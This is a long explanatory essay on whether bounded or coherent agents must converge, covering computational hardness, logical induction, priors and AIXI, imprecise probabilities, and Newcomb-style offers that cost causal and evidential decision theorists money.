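Robert, the hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's example, only rearranged his shopping list, but he ended up buying as if he had put a price on a life. Choosing the best purchases for a fixed budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. With fifty possible purchases, there are over a quadrillion combinations. If Robert found the best combination for every list, his rearranging would have to amount to solving the knapsack problem, whatever he was thinking about.

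Bales reports a general form of this argument, crediting 2018 work by Iris van Rooij and colleagues and by Peter Bossaerts and colleagues. An agent that always chose as if it maximized expected utility would somehow have solved an intractable problem, so we shouldn't expect any agent to choose this way.

Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because an agent can exactly maximize expected utility if its model of the world is coarse enough. An agent that tracks ten binary variables instead of thirty needs only 1,023 probabilities. But there are 30,045,015 ways to choose the ten, so two agents could each be perfectly coherent within their own models and have no variable in common. If one forecasts rain from the barometer and the other from the clouds, they will disagree on days when the barometer is low and the sky is clear.

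An AI could instead settle for the approximate coherence that Bales predicts, but that can be hard too. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note from a Princeton laboratory, cites a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that even approximating the probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The note suggests that an agent may not need the probabilities. For some distributions, a program can quickly generate random outcomes with the right frequencies, even though no program can quickly calculate the probabilities on standard assumptions.

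Suppose a $50 ticket pays $100 with 55% probability. An agent can't calculate this probability, but it can simulate the draw. It runs five simulations and buys the ticket if it wins in most of them, so it buys about 59% of the time. Two identical copies of this agent, using different random numbers, will make different choices about 48% of the time. With 101 simulations each, they will differ about 26% of the time, and with 1,001, less than 1% of the time. Here more computation makes the copies agree more often, but running 1,001 simulations takes each copy about 200 times as much work as running five.

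### When partial repair helps

An agent that can't become fully coherent might still become less incoherent. Whether this improves its position depends on which repairs it makes.

The agent discussed earlier gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. One measure of its incoherence is how much it is certain to lose if it buys a $100 ticket on each side at its own prices. We can also measure the accuracy of its credences by their squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between its credence in each claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

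| Credences in heads and tails | Certain loss | Error if heads | Error if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% | $30 | 0.650 | 0.450 |
| 52.5%, 62.5% | $15 | 0.616 | 0.416 |
| 45%, 55% | $0 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 90%, 10% | $0 | 0.020 | 1.620 |

If the agent lowers both credences by the same amount, every step toward coherence reduces its certain loss and makes it more accurate, however the coin lands, so it benefits even if it stops halfway. The credences in the last row are also coherent, but an agent that jumped to them would be much less accurate if the coin landed tails. If the coin is fair, the agent's average error would rise from 0.55 to 0.82. Becoming coherent therefore protects the agent from a Dutch book but doesn't necessarily make its beliefs more accurate.

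Repairing one fault can also create another. The bettor who gave Arrow and Bolt a 30% chance each, but "Arrow or Bolt" only 50%, could lose $10 for certain. Suppose it also gives "another horse" 50%. It notices that 30 and 30 make 60, and raises "Arrow or Bolt" to 60%. Now it will pay $60 for a ticket on "Arrow or Bolt" and $50 for one on "another horse". Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so the bettor can still lose $10 for certain. To become coherent, it must also lower "another horse" to 40%. It could instead have left both 50% credences alone and cut Arrow and Bolt to 25% each, so two bettors with identical faults could end up with different odds on every horse.

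Sometimes one fault protects an agent from another. Suppose the agent with the 60% and 70% credences never pays more than three-quarters of what it thinks a ticket is worth. If it values every dollar equally, this is a mistake by the standard of expected utility, because it will refuse to pay $50 for a ticket it values at $60. But it will pay at most $97.50 for the two tickets together, and one of them is sure to pay $100. If it stops being too cautious before it corrects its credences, it will pay up to $130 for the same pair.

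### Heuristics that are worth their cost

Cognitive scientists have developed a way to judge an agent's shortcuts without requiring it to be coherent, which they call resource-rational analysis. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. The best heuristic for an agent is the one, among those its hardware can run, with the highest value of

average utility of the resulting choices − cost of the time and computation used.

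The average is over the tasks the agent actually faces. The best heuristic can therefore change with the tasks, the hardware or the penalty for delay, even if the agent's utilities and prior stay the same.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π, which an agent could learn by calculation alone but usually doesn't know. Suppose two agents care only about money, have the same prior, and each assign a probability of 10% to this digit being a 7. Someone offers each of them a $9 ticket that pays $100 if it is. Calculating the digit would cost the first agent $2 and the second, which has slower hardware, $20.

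| Agent | Average gain if it buys at once | Average gain if it calculates first and buys only if the digit is a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | $1.00 | $7.10 |
| Slow | $1.00 | −$10.90 |

Both agents make the best use of their hardware, but the fast one calculates the digit and turns the ticket down unless the digit is a 7, while the slow one buys the ticket.

Whether the two agents disagree depends on the stakes. With the price fixed at 9% of the prize, they follow different procedures only for prizes between about $25 and $247. If the price and the prize were a thousand times larger, both agents would calculate the digit and make the same choice. If they were a hundred times smaller, neither agent would calculate it, and both would buy. Differences in hardware may therefore matter least in the most important decisions, provided that both agents can do the calculation.

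For many problems, no single heuristic is always best. Suppose Robert has $10 million left and follows the rule of buying whatever saves the most lives per dollar until nothing else fits. A colleague with the same values buys the cheapest items first. They can choose from a $6 million clinic that would save 66 people and two $5 million programs that would save 50 each. Robert buys the clinic and saves 66 people, while his colleague buys both programs and saves 100. If the clinic would save 150 people instead, Robert's rule does better. Neither rule is best for every list, so each has a reason to keep the rule that suits the lists he usually gets.

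With three items, agents could check every combination. But each extra item doubles the number of combinations, so a machine a million times faster could handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Cleverer methods do better on many lists, but they are also shortcuts that an agent has to find.

### A computable standard of non-exploitation

Both agents with the lottery ticket were incoherent when they gave the digit of π a 10% probability of being a 7. Mathematics determines whether it is a 7. If it is, that claim follows logically from any other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be at least as confident in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability don't allow an agent to be uncertain about the digit just because it hasn't finished calculating it.

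Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard that a computer program can meet. They imagine a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The probabilities serve as prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 50 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

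A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day. Its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Each day, we can value the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

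Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If at least one of two sentences is proven to be true, and the reasoner prices them at 20 and 30 cents, the trader can spend $5 on ten shares of each, which together are worth at least $10.

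*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as, roughly, a computable reasoning process that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a process exists by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through a list of all such strategies and combines more of them each day into a single trading firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most a tiny amount.

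For this search to succeed, a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

A logical inductor's probabilities often reflect a pattern before it can prove the individual cases. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Suppose a program generates groups of seven sentences, and exactly three in each group are true, but it is hard to work out which three. The inductor's probabilities for the seven will eventually sum to about 3. This is a form of approximate coherence, since the probabilities roughly satisfy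 a logical constraint even though the inductor hasn't determined which sentences are true.

A logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit of infinitely many days. The probability it assigns to each sentence converges, and the limiting values together obey the laws of probability exactly. In general, there is no guarantee of how soon an inductor gets close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day by which an inductor will be confident of it. They call their algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't choose which questions to work on.

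Many different reasoners meet the logical induction criterion. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. Two inductors could therefore disagree about almost everything for the first billion days. An inductor's prices also depend on the order in which its algorithm lists the traders. A designer can save computing time by defending only against traders with a tighter time limit, but a more powerful trader might then exploit the resulting reasoner.

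All logical inductors working from the same axioms agree in the very long run about what those axioms prove or refute. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, its final probability must be above 0 and below 1, but the standard doesn't fix the number. At any time when they have to act, reasoners can also disagree a great deal and still be safe from exploitation by efficient traders.

### Omohundro's order of designs

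In 2012 Omohundro argued that agents with limited computing power fall into a natural order. He imagined a fully rational designer that considers a class of programs with limited computing power and picks the one whose actions have the highest expected utility by the designer's own utility function and prior. He expected the best program to pass through a series of types as the limit on computing power rises.

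| Type of program | How it chooses | A setting in which it is fully rational |
|---|---|---|
| Constant action | It always does the same thing | A line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right |
| Stimulus and response | It looks up an action for what it senses | A grid with a reward at the center and punishments at the edge |
| Simple learning | It estimates a few unknown facts and uses them | Two levers with unknown payoffs |
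| Deliberation | It builds models of its surroundings and plans with them | One of several complex worlds, with too little memory to store the best responses for all of them |

With still more computing power, a program would model parts of its own reasoning, then become able to redesign itself completely, and finally follow the exact formula. Omohundro saw a similar progression in nature, from viruses, which only respond, to bacteria, which store information, and animals, which deliberate. He expected each increase in computing power to bring a smaller benefit than the last. This would explain why insects survive alongside mammals, since a small brain is a better use of resources in a simple enough niche.

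This account gives a reason to expect two machines with large budgets and complex tasks to be broadly similar, since both will probably build models and plan with them, whatever they started as. But two planners can model different variables or search through plans differently, and Omohundro says that the precise structures depend on the environment. Two designers with the same budget but different utility functions would also generally choose different programs.

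The account also assumes a designer with no computational limits. A self-improving machine designs itself, so it must choose its next version with the heuristics it already has. If Robert and his colleague were programs choosing which upgrades to buy, Robert's rule might lead him to buy one large upgrade while his colleague bought two small ones, and they would then make their next choices with different upgrades installed.

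## Utilities and priors that coherence leaves open

Two agents with unlimited computing power would need no heuristics, but they could both be coherent and still disagree about almost everything. The coherence axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, and its credences too, but they don't determine what the agent wants or what it believes before it sees any evidence.

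Some critics argue that the freedom over utilities is so great that coherence rules out no behavior at all.

### How dated outcomes excuse any behavior

An agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It has lost three cents and seems to have circular preferences.

But perhaps the agent wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Suppose having the right food at the right time is worth two pennies to it, and any other food is worth nothing.

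| What the agent does | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the apple | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops at the banana | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Stops at the carrot | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Goes all the way round | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

With these utilities, going round the circle is the agent's best option. People often make trades like this. In an example from Grace, a traveler pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveler, who wanted to spend time in Paris and then return home.

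The same construction works for any agent. The utility function assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. The agent then gets the highest possible total, whether it builds bridges or twitches on the ground. This triviality objection is behind Rohin Shah's argument that learning that a machine maximizes expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

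Grace argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences. She adds that coherence can be informative even if it excludes no behavior, as long as it makes some behaviors more likely than others. She thinks few incoherent agents would become coherent agents that want an exact sequence of twitches. An AI with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about something more ordinary, such as money, points or clicks, and becoming coherent will make it pursue that with less waste. She compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities, and so spends much of its effort starting and canceling projects. She offers these ideas as plausible hypotheses and hasn't tested them.

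### Restricting what utilities can be about

Another reply is to limit what the utility function can depend on. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does this for an agent that moves between states in a deterministic world for a fixed number of steps, where utility depends only on the final state. It proves that some policies are not optimal for any such utility function, except the trivial one that values every final state equally.

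Suppose that at every step the commuter can stay where it is or move to either of the other two cities for free. Its policy is to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco, from San Francisco to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to Palo Alto. If it is in Palo Alto at the last step, it chooses San Francisco over the other two cities, so San Francisco must be at least as good a final state as either of them. By the same reasoning, Berkeley and Palo Alto must each be at least as good as the other two. All three must therefore be equally good, and the commuter can't be trying to end up in any particular city.

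An agent that always stays where it is fails the test in the same way, while one that heads for Berkeley from everywhere passes. The test doesn't require an exploiter or any trades. It also works for nearly optimal agents. If an agent always gets within $5 of the best possible result, and sometimes chooses Berkeley over Palo Alto and sometimes the reverse, the two cities can differ in value by at most $5.

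The restriction to final states is essential because, according to the post, any policy is again optimal for some set of rewards if intermediate steps can also be rewarded. The post's conclusion is that coherence constrains an agent's policy when the agent acts now to affect something much later. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and the proof fails otherwise.

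To apply such a theorem to a real machine, we have to assume that the machine cares mainly about later results, and we have to describe those results coarsely enough. If the final state includes the taxi receipts in the commuter's pocket, two journeys that end in Palo Alto can lead to different final states, and the commuter might prefer the one with more receipts. Unless we also assume that the commuter doesn't care about receipts, the theorem allows nearly as much as before.

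Another common restriction is to assume that the agent cares how it uses some resource, such as money or energy, only because of what the resource can get it. Under this assumption, the fruit trader has wasted three cents. But this too is an assumption about the trader, and it would be false of someone who enjoys shopping.

These assumptions may well be true of many AI systems. If a training process grades an agent only on its final result, and detours take time or lose points, training will tend to remove them. A process that grades every step or the agent's manner gives less reason to expect this. In either case, support for the assumptions comes from how people build and train the system, not from the axioms.

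Restricting utilities to final states also does little to make agents want the same things. Counting ties, there are thirteen ways to rank three cities, and the theorem excludes only the one where all three tie. If the agent also faces gambles, each of the six rankings without ties fits infinitely many utility functions that lead to different choices.

### The same evidence and different estimates

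Even if we knew exactly what an agent wanted, we couldn't predict its behavior without knowing its credences. An agent that cares only about money might keep trading fruit in a circle because it believes that every trade has a 5% chance of winning it a dollar.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from before taking its evidence into account. Suppose two agents want to know how often the seeds of a new plant variety sprout. Each spreads its credence over the possible rates between 0 and 1 using a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After some seeds have been planted, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule gives the next seed a probability of sprouting of

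(a + number that sprouted) / (a + b + number planted).

The hopeful agent starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, under which all rates are equally likely. The doubtful agent starts from Beta(1,99), which puts most of the probability on rates close to zero.

| Seeds that sprouted | Hopeful agent's estimate | Doubtful agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None planted yet | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
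| 800 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both agents are coherent at every stage, and neither can be Dutch-booked. After ten seeds, a dealer could pay the doubtful agent 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next seed sprouts, and sell an identical ticket to the hopeful agent for 70 cents. The dealer makes 60 cents whatever happens, but each agent thinks it got a good price, and neither has accepted a sure loss. Only an owner who had to cover both agents' losses would have a reason to bring their estimates together.

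### When opinions merge

The two estimates get closer as the evidence grows, and a theorem that the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 explains why. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for everything they might observe in an endless sequence. The theorem requires only absolute continuity, which means that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P does. As the agents see more of the sequence and update on it, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the sequence shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, each agent is certain that they will come to agree.

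The hopeful and doubtful agents satisfy the condition in both directions, because each puts some credence near every possible rate. Coherence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one agent is certain that exactly half of all seeds sprout in the long run, and another is certain that 60% do. Each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects. Both can be coherent, but their forecasts won't converge, however many seeds they observe.

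The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. If 80% of the seeds sprout, the hopeful and doubtful agents need to observe more than 7,000 seeds before their estimates are within one percentage point of each other, and they may have to decide what to plant long before then.

For some questions, no relevant evidence arrives. Suppose the agents also disagree about whether the new variety would survive a severe drought. One thinks it 90% likely and the other 20%. If there has been no such drought, and both think sprouting is unrelated to surviving one, they can watch a million seeds without changing either estimate. The theorem guarantees agreement about the rest of a sequence that they go on observing, so it doesn't help a farmer who must choose a crop before the first drought.

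An agent's prior can also stop it from gathering evidence. Suppose planting a seed costs 40 cents and a sprouted seed sells for $1. The hopeful agent expects to make 10 cents on its first seed, so it plants one. The doubtful agent expects to lose 39 cents. It might still plant a seed to learn more, in case the true rate is high enough to be profitable. But under Beta(1,99), the probability of a rate above 40% is about one in 10²². Even if it could plant a billion trillion seeds, it would expect to gain less than a tenth of a cent from knowing the true rate. So it plants nothing, and its estimate stays at 1% unless it can watch someone else's field. If 80% of the seeds would in fact have sprouted, it misses an average profit of 40 cents a seed without violating any axiom.

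### A prior for every agent

Agents would agree more often if they all started from the same prior. The best-known candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the observations, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a series of observations is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that series. The prior formalizes Occam's razor, the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, but no computer can calculate these probabilities exactly.

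The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, however. What takes three bits on one machine may take twenty on another. Suppose U and V are two machines, each able to run any program, and an interpreter that is c bits long lets U run V's programs. Every program for V then has an equivalent for U that is only c bits longer, so

probability using U ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × probability using V.

The factor 2⁻ᶜ stays the same however much evidence comes in, which limits how much worse a predictor can do by using U instead of V. Even over an endless sequence, its total surprise will be at most c bits greater. One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the predictor using U could still favor the wrong answer on a thousand yes-or-no questions.

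The two predictors can also disagree completely about a question that matters now. Suppose the hypothesis that a certain pattern will continue forever takes three bits on U and twenty on V, while the hypothesis that it will continue until the end of 2030 and then reverse takes twenty on U and three on V. Because both hypotheses fit everything that happens before 2031 equally well, the predictor using U will favor the first by 131,072 to 1 until then, and the predictor using V will favor the second by the same odds.

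For agents that act, the choice of machine can do permanent damage. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in 2015 for AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. They take any rule of behavior that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and put most of the prior's weight on a world that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule, after which the agent never receives reward again.

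Suppose this world gets 99% of the weight, the original universal prior gets the other 1%, and the most reward the agent can ever collect is 1. The agent expects 0.2 if it follows the rule and at most 0.01 if it breaks it, so it follows the rule. While it does, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so the evidence never lowers the 99%. The agent will do nothing forever, even if it could have collected 0.9. The new prior is still as universal as the old one, because every hypothesis keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight.

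Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy is dominated when the possible worlds include every computable one, because for any policy, some world rewards it and punishes the alternatives. An agent that drives in circles might live in a world where anyone who drove in circles later receives a fortune. Its policy looks wasteful only under a prior that makes such worlds unlikely.

### Principles other than winning

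In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) dispute the view that we can choose norms of rationality by seeing which ones perform best. They argue that Dutch books, representation theorems and the complete class theorem show at most that an agent is disposed to follow a dominated strategy unless its behavior fits some prior and some utility function. That prior may have nothing to do with the beliefs the agent would endorse.

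They find that other meanings of good performance don't settle the matter either. Some methods, including logical induction, do well in the limit of endless data. But we never directly observe many of the results we care about most, such as whether a change to an advanced AI system prevents a catastrophe, and we may not get a second try. A method's past success is evidence about a new problem only if similar causes are at work in both. For example, trusting your intuition may work for judging people but fail for picking stocks. To tell which problems are alike, we need beliefs about causes, and if past success has to justify those beliefs too, the justification never ends.

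They conclude that agents have to rely on principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor and the principle of indifference. We can't defend Occam's razor by its record, because the hypothesis that it will stop working tomorrow fits the record equally well, and we would reject that hypothesis only for being more complicated. The principle of indifference gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any, so its results depend on how an agent divides them up. If the possibilities are that the plant survives the drought or dies, survival gets a probability of one half. If death is split into dying of thirst and dying from pests, survival gets one third. Two agents could therefore accept the same principle and still start from different priors.

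If avoiding dominated strategies doesn't select a prior, then pressure to avoid them won't give two agents the same one. One commenter objected that nobody believes avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what an agent should do. That may be true of decision theorists, but the point still matters for predicting how alike coherent agents will be.

### Imprecise probabilities

Clifton and DiGiovanni favor suspending judgment when no principle settles a belief. An agent can do this with imprecise probabilities, using a set of probability distributions instead of one. For example, the distributions might give a plant anywhere from a 20% to a 90% chance of surviving a drought. Under a common rule, the agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

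This produces preferential gaps even in an agent whose utilities are complete. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the plant survives the next severe drought. Its expected value runs from $20 to $90, so the agent has no preference between the ticket and $50. Taking a dollar off the ticket doesn't change this. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that such an agent can still avoid sure losses by following Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for agents with gaps, and picking any plan it permits. They allow that someone might prefer a single precise prior as a simpler way to avoid dominated strategies, but the reason for choosing it would then be simplicity, since the agent can avoid those strategies without it.

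A commenter argued that avoiding dominated strategies still brings in a precise prior, because some precise distribution fits the agent's behavior, and the commenter thought this distribution must belong to the agent's set. The other side replied that the distribution only describes what the agent does. The commenter answered that the agent would at least have to bet at that distribution's odds, and the other side agreed.

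In another exchange under the post, a commenter imagined Alice, who has imprecise credences and makes a new plan at every step. She finds the plans that are permissible at that moment, picks one by some further criterion, and takes the next action in that plan. The commenter asked whether she would become inconsistent over time unless she always planned from some fixed earlier standpoint. The reply was that she probably would, unless she also checked her plans from the earlier standpoint, as Dynamic Strong Maximality requires.

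The drought ticket shows why the check matters. Suppose Alice owns the ticket and can sell it for $50, then buy it back for $51. She plans to sell it and keep the money, which is permissible. Once she has the $50, she considers only the choice still ahead of her. She has no preference between keeping the $50 and having the ticket less a dollar, so she may buy the ticket back and end up a dollar poorer. Before the sale, selling the ticket and buying it back was worse than keeping it under every distribution in her set, so the check would have ruled out that plan.

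The reply conceded that the check takes computation, but treated the check as part of an ideal standard, not as advice for agents with limited resources. Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that a person at one time and the same person later are different decision makers. On that view, the later Alice has no duty to avoid a loss that appears only from the earlier Alice's standpoint. If two copies of Alice both make the check, neither will lose the dollar, but one may keep the ticket while the other takes the $50.

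## The decision theory that coherence leaves open

Two agents can have the same utilities, prior and evidence, both maximize expected utility, and still make opposite choices. The expected-utility formula weights each state of the world by a probability, but more than one probability is available when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. A decision theory is a rule for evaluating acts given utilities and probabilities. The three main rivals, causal, evidential and updateless decision theory, differ over which probabilities to use and how much of its evidence an agent should update on before evaluating its options.

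### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice agents make, and the agent knows all this. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick found two ways of reasoning about the problem that both seem valid.

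Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given that the agent performs the act. If P(s | A) is the agent's credence in state s given act A, then

EU(A) = P(s₁ | A) × u(A, s₁) + P(s₂ | A) × u(A, s₂) + … + P(sₙ | A) × u(A, sₙ).

Suppose for simplicity that utility equals dollars. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't.

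| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what it would cause. The predictor filled or didn't fill the box yesterday, and nothing the agent does now can change that. The agent therefore uses the same probability p that the box is full when evaluating either option. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The agent takes both, since that brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor did.

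The two agents disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The evidential and causal ways of calculating expected utility each have their own representation theorem. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey supplied one for the evidential theory in the 1960s, and James Joyce supplied one for the causal theory in 1999. Using axioms to decide between the two calculations therefore requires first choosing between two sets of axioms.

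Making both boxes transparent leads to the third theory. The predictor now fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that causal and evidential agents both take both boxes here. An agent that sees the million already knows what the boxes contain, so its choice gives it no new evidence about them, and taking both gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But because both kinds of agent would do this, they find the second box empty 99% of the time and get $11,000 on average. If they could bind themselves in advance to take one box on seeing the million, they would average $990,010.

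Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses a policy for responding to its observations before taking them into account. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility and then carries it out. It also treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, so if a predictor runs the same algorithm, both runs must give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, wrote that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalize the idea of a choice as an algorithm's output.

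| Decision theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes, million visible |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both |
| Evidential | Takes one | Takes both |
| Updateless | Takes one | Takes one |

### An offer that costs causal agents money

Causal agents leave Newcomb's problem with less than evidential agents do, but they still gain $1,000 and would refuse to pay more than that to play, so the problem doesn't show that they are exploitable. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that causal agents accept and lose money on.

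A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller agree that her predictions are 75% accurate.

Suppose a causal buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that she predicted it would buy nothing, a 50% chance that she predicted the first box, and a 40% chance that she predicted the second. The first box then has a 50% chance of containing $3, and the second has a 60% chance. The buyer can't affect the contents, so it values the second box at $1.80 and buys it. It would buy a box whatever its credences were. At least one box always contains money, so the two probabilities add up to at least 100%. At least one of them must therefore be 50% or more, which makes that box worth at least $1.50 to the buyer.

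But the seller probably predicted whichever box the buyer chooses. That box has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average. The buyer agrees with this valuation after paying, because it then knows which box it chose. An evidential buyer treats buying a box as evidence about its contents before deciding, so it declines both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, the buyer knows that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. The seller proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. The buyer expects to choose a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers, so paying is a dominated strategy. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, because someone else could make the prediction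 and give her the boxes already sealed.

Omohundro expected that an agent without vulnerabilities would maximize expected utility. This buyer maximizes expected utility on both Monday and Tuesday and foresees every offer, yet is still certain to lose 20 cents. An agent that used evidential decision theory on Monday but expected to use causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay, so the vulnerability comes from Tuesday's choice.

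### How causal theorists can respond

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. This matters because a causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer will value one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the one it buys will be worth about 99 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

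If the buyer instead chose by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, it would get a full box half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than buying the box the agent thinks is more likely to be full, so an agent can follow the theory and never toss a coin. And if the seller can see the toss and empties both boxes whenever it happens, a causal buyer has a reason not to toss.

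One can also attribute the 20-cent loss to a reasonable change of perspective. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box before the predictor examines the agent, but would take both boxes afterward. Few decision theorists count this against causal decision theory, because committing can affect the box's contents only before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer's evaluation changes only because it treats its current choice differently from its future ones.

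In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal agents in a related game for pairs of players. Causal players lose $5 each, while evidential players gain $5 on average. He objects that the game matches causal players with each other. A causal player with an evidential partner would win $15 on average. With a causal partner, she would lose $15 on average if she chose differently, so on his view she made the best choice available. That defense is harder to apply to the two-box offer, because a buyer who declines loses nothing. A causal theorist could only answer that, by the buyer's credences at the time, declining would give up an expected gain of at least 50 cents.

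Some causal theorists prefer to modify the theory. One proposal allows only ratifiable acts, which still look best by causal standards once the agent knows it will perform them. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is ratifiable, but none of the buyer's three options is. An agent that knows it will buy the first box would rather buy the second, and one that knows it will decline would rather buy something.

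Another option is for the agent to follow the policy it would have chosen by causal reasoning at the start. This saves the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel one of them. It doesn't help with the simpler offer, which involves only one decision, so the buyer still loses 25 cents on average.

It also makes behavior depend on trivial events. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the agent's policy starts with the peppermint decision, it predates the scan, so the agent takes one box. Without that decision, the policy starts on Saturday, after the scan, and the agent takes both.

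A causal buyer does better with imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. The set could include one distribution on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and the buyer could judge each option by its expected value on the distribution where that option does worst. If each box has only a 25% chance of being full on some distribution, the buyer values buying either one at a 25-cent loss and declines. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. A causal agent can therefore protect itself from this offer without becoming evidential, but only by giving up the single probability distribution that Omohundro expected it to have.

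### Offers that cost evidential agents money

Evidential agents also have problems. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, at a company it has invested in. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program's actions perfectly. She writes to the program, explaining her scheme and asking for $100 million, in only two cases: there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse.

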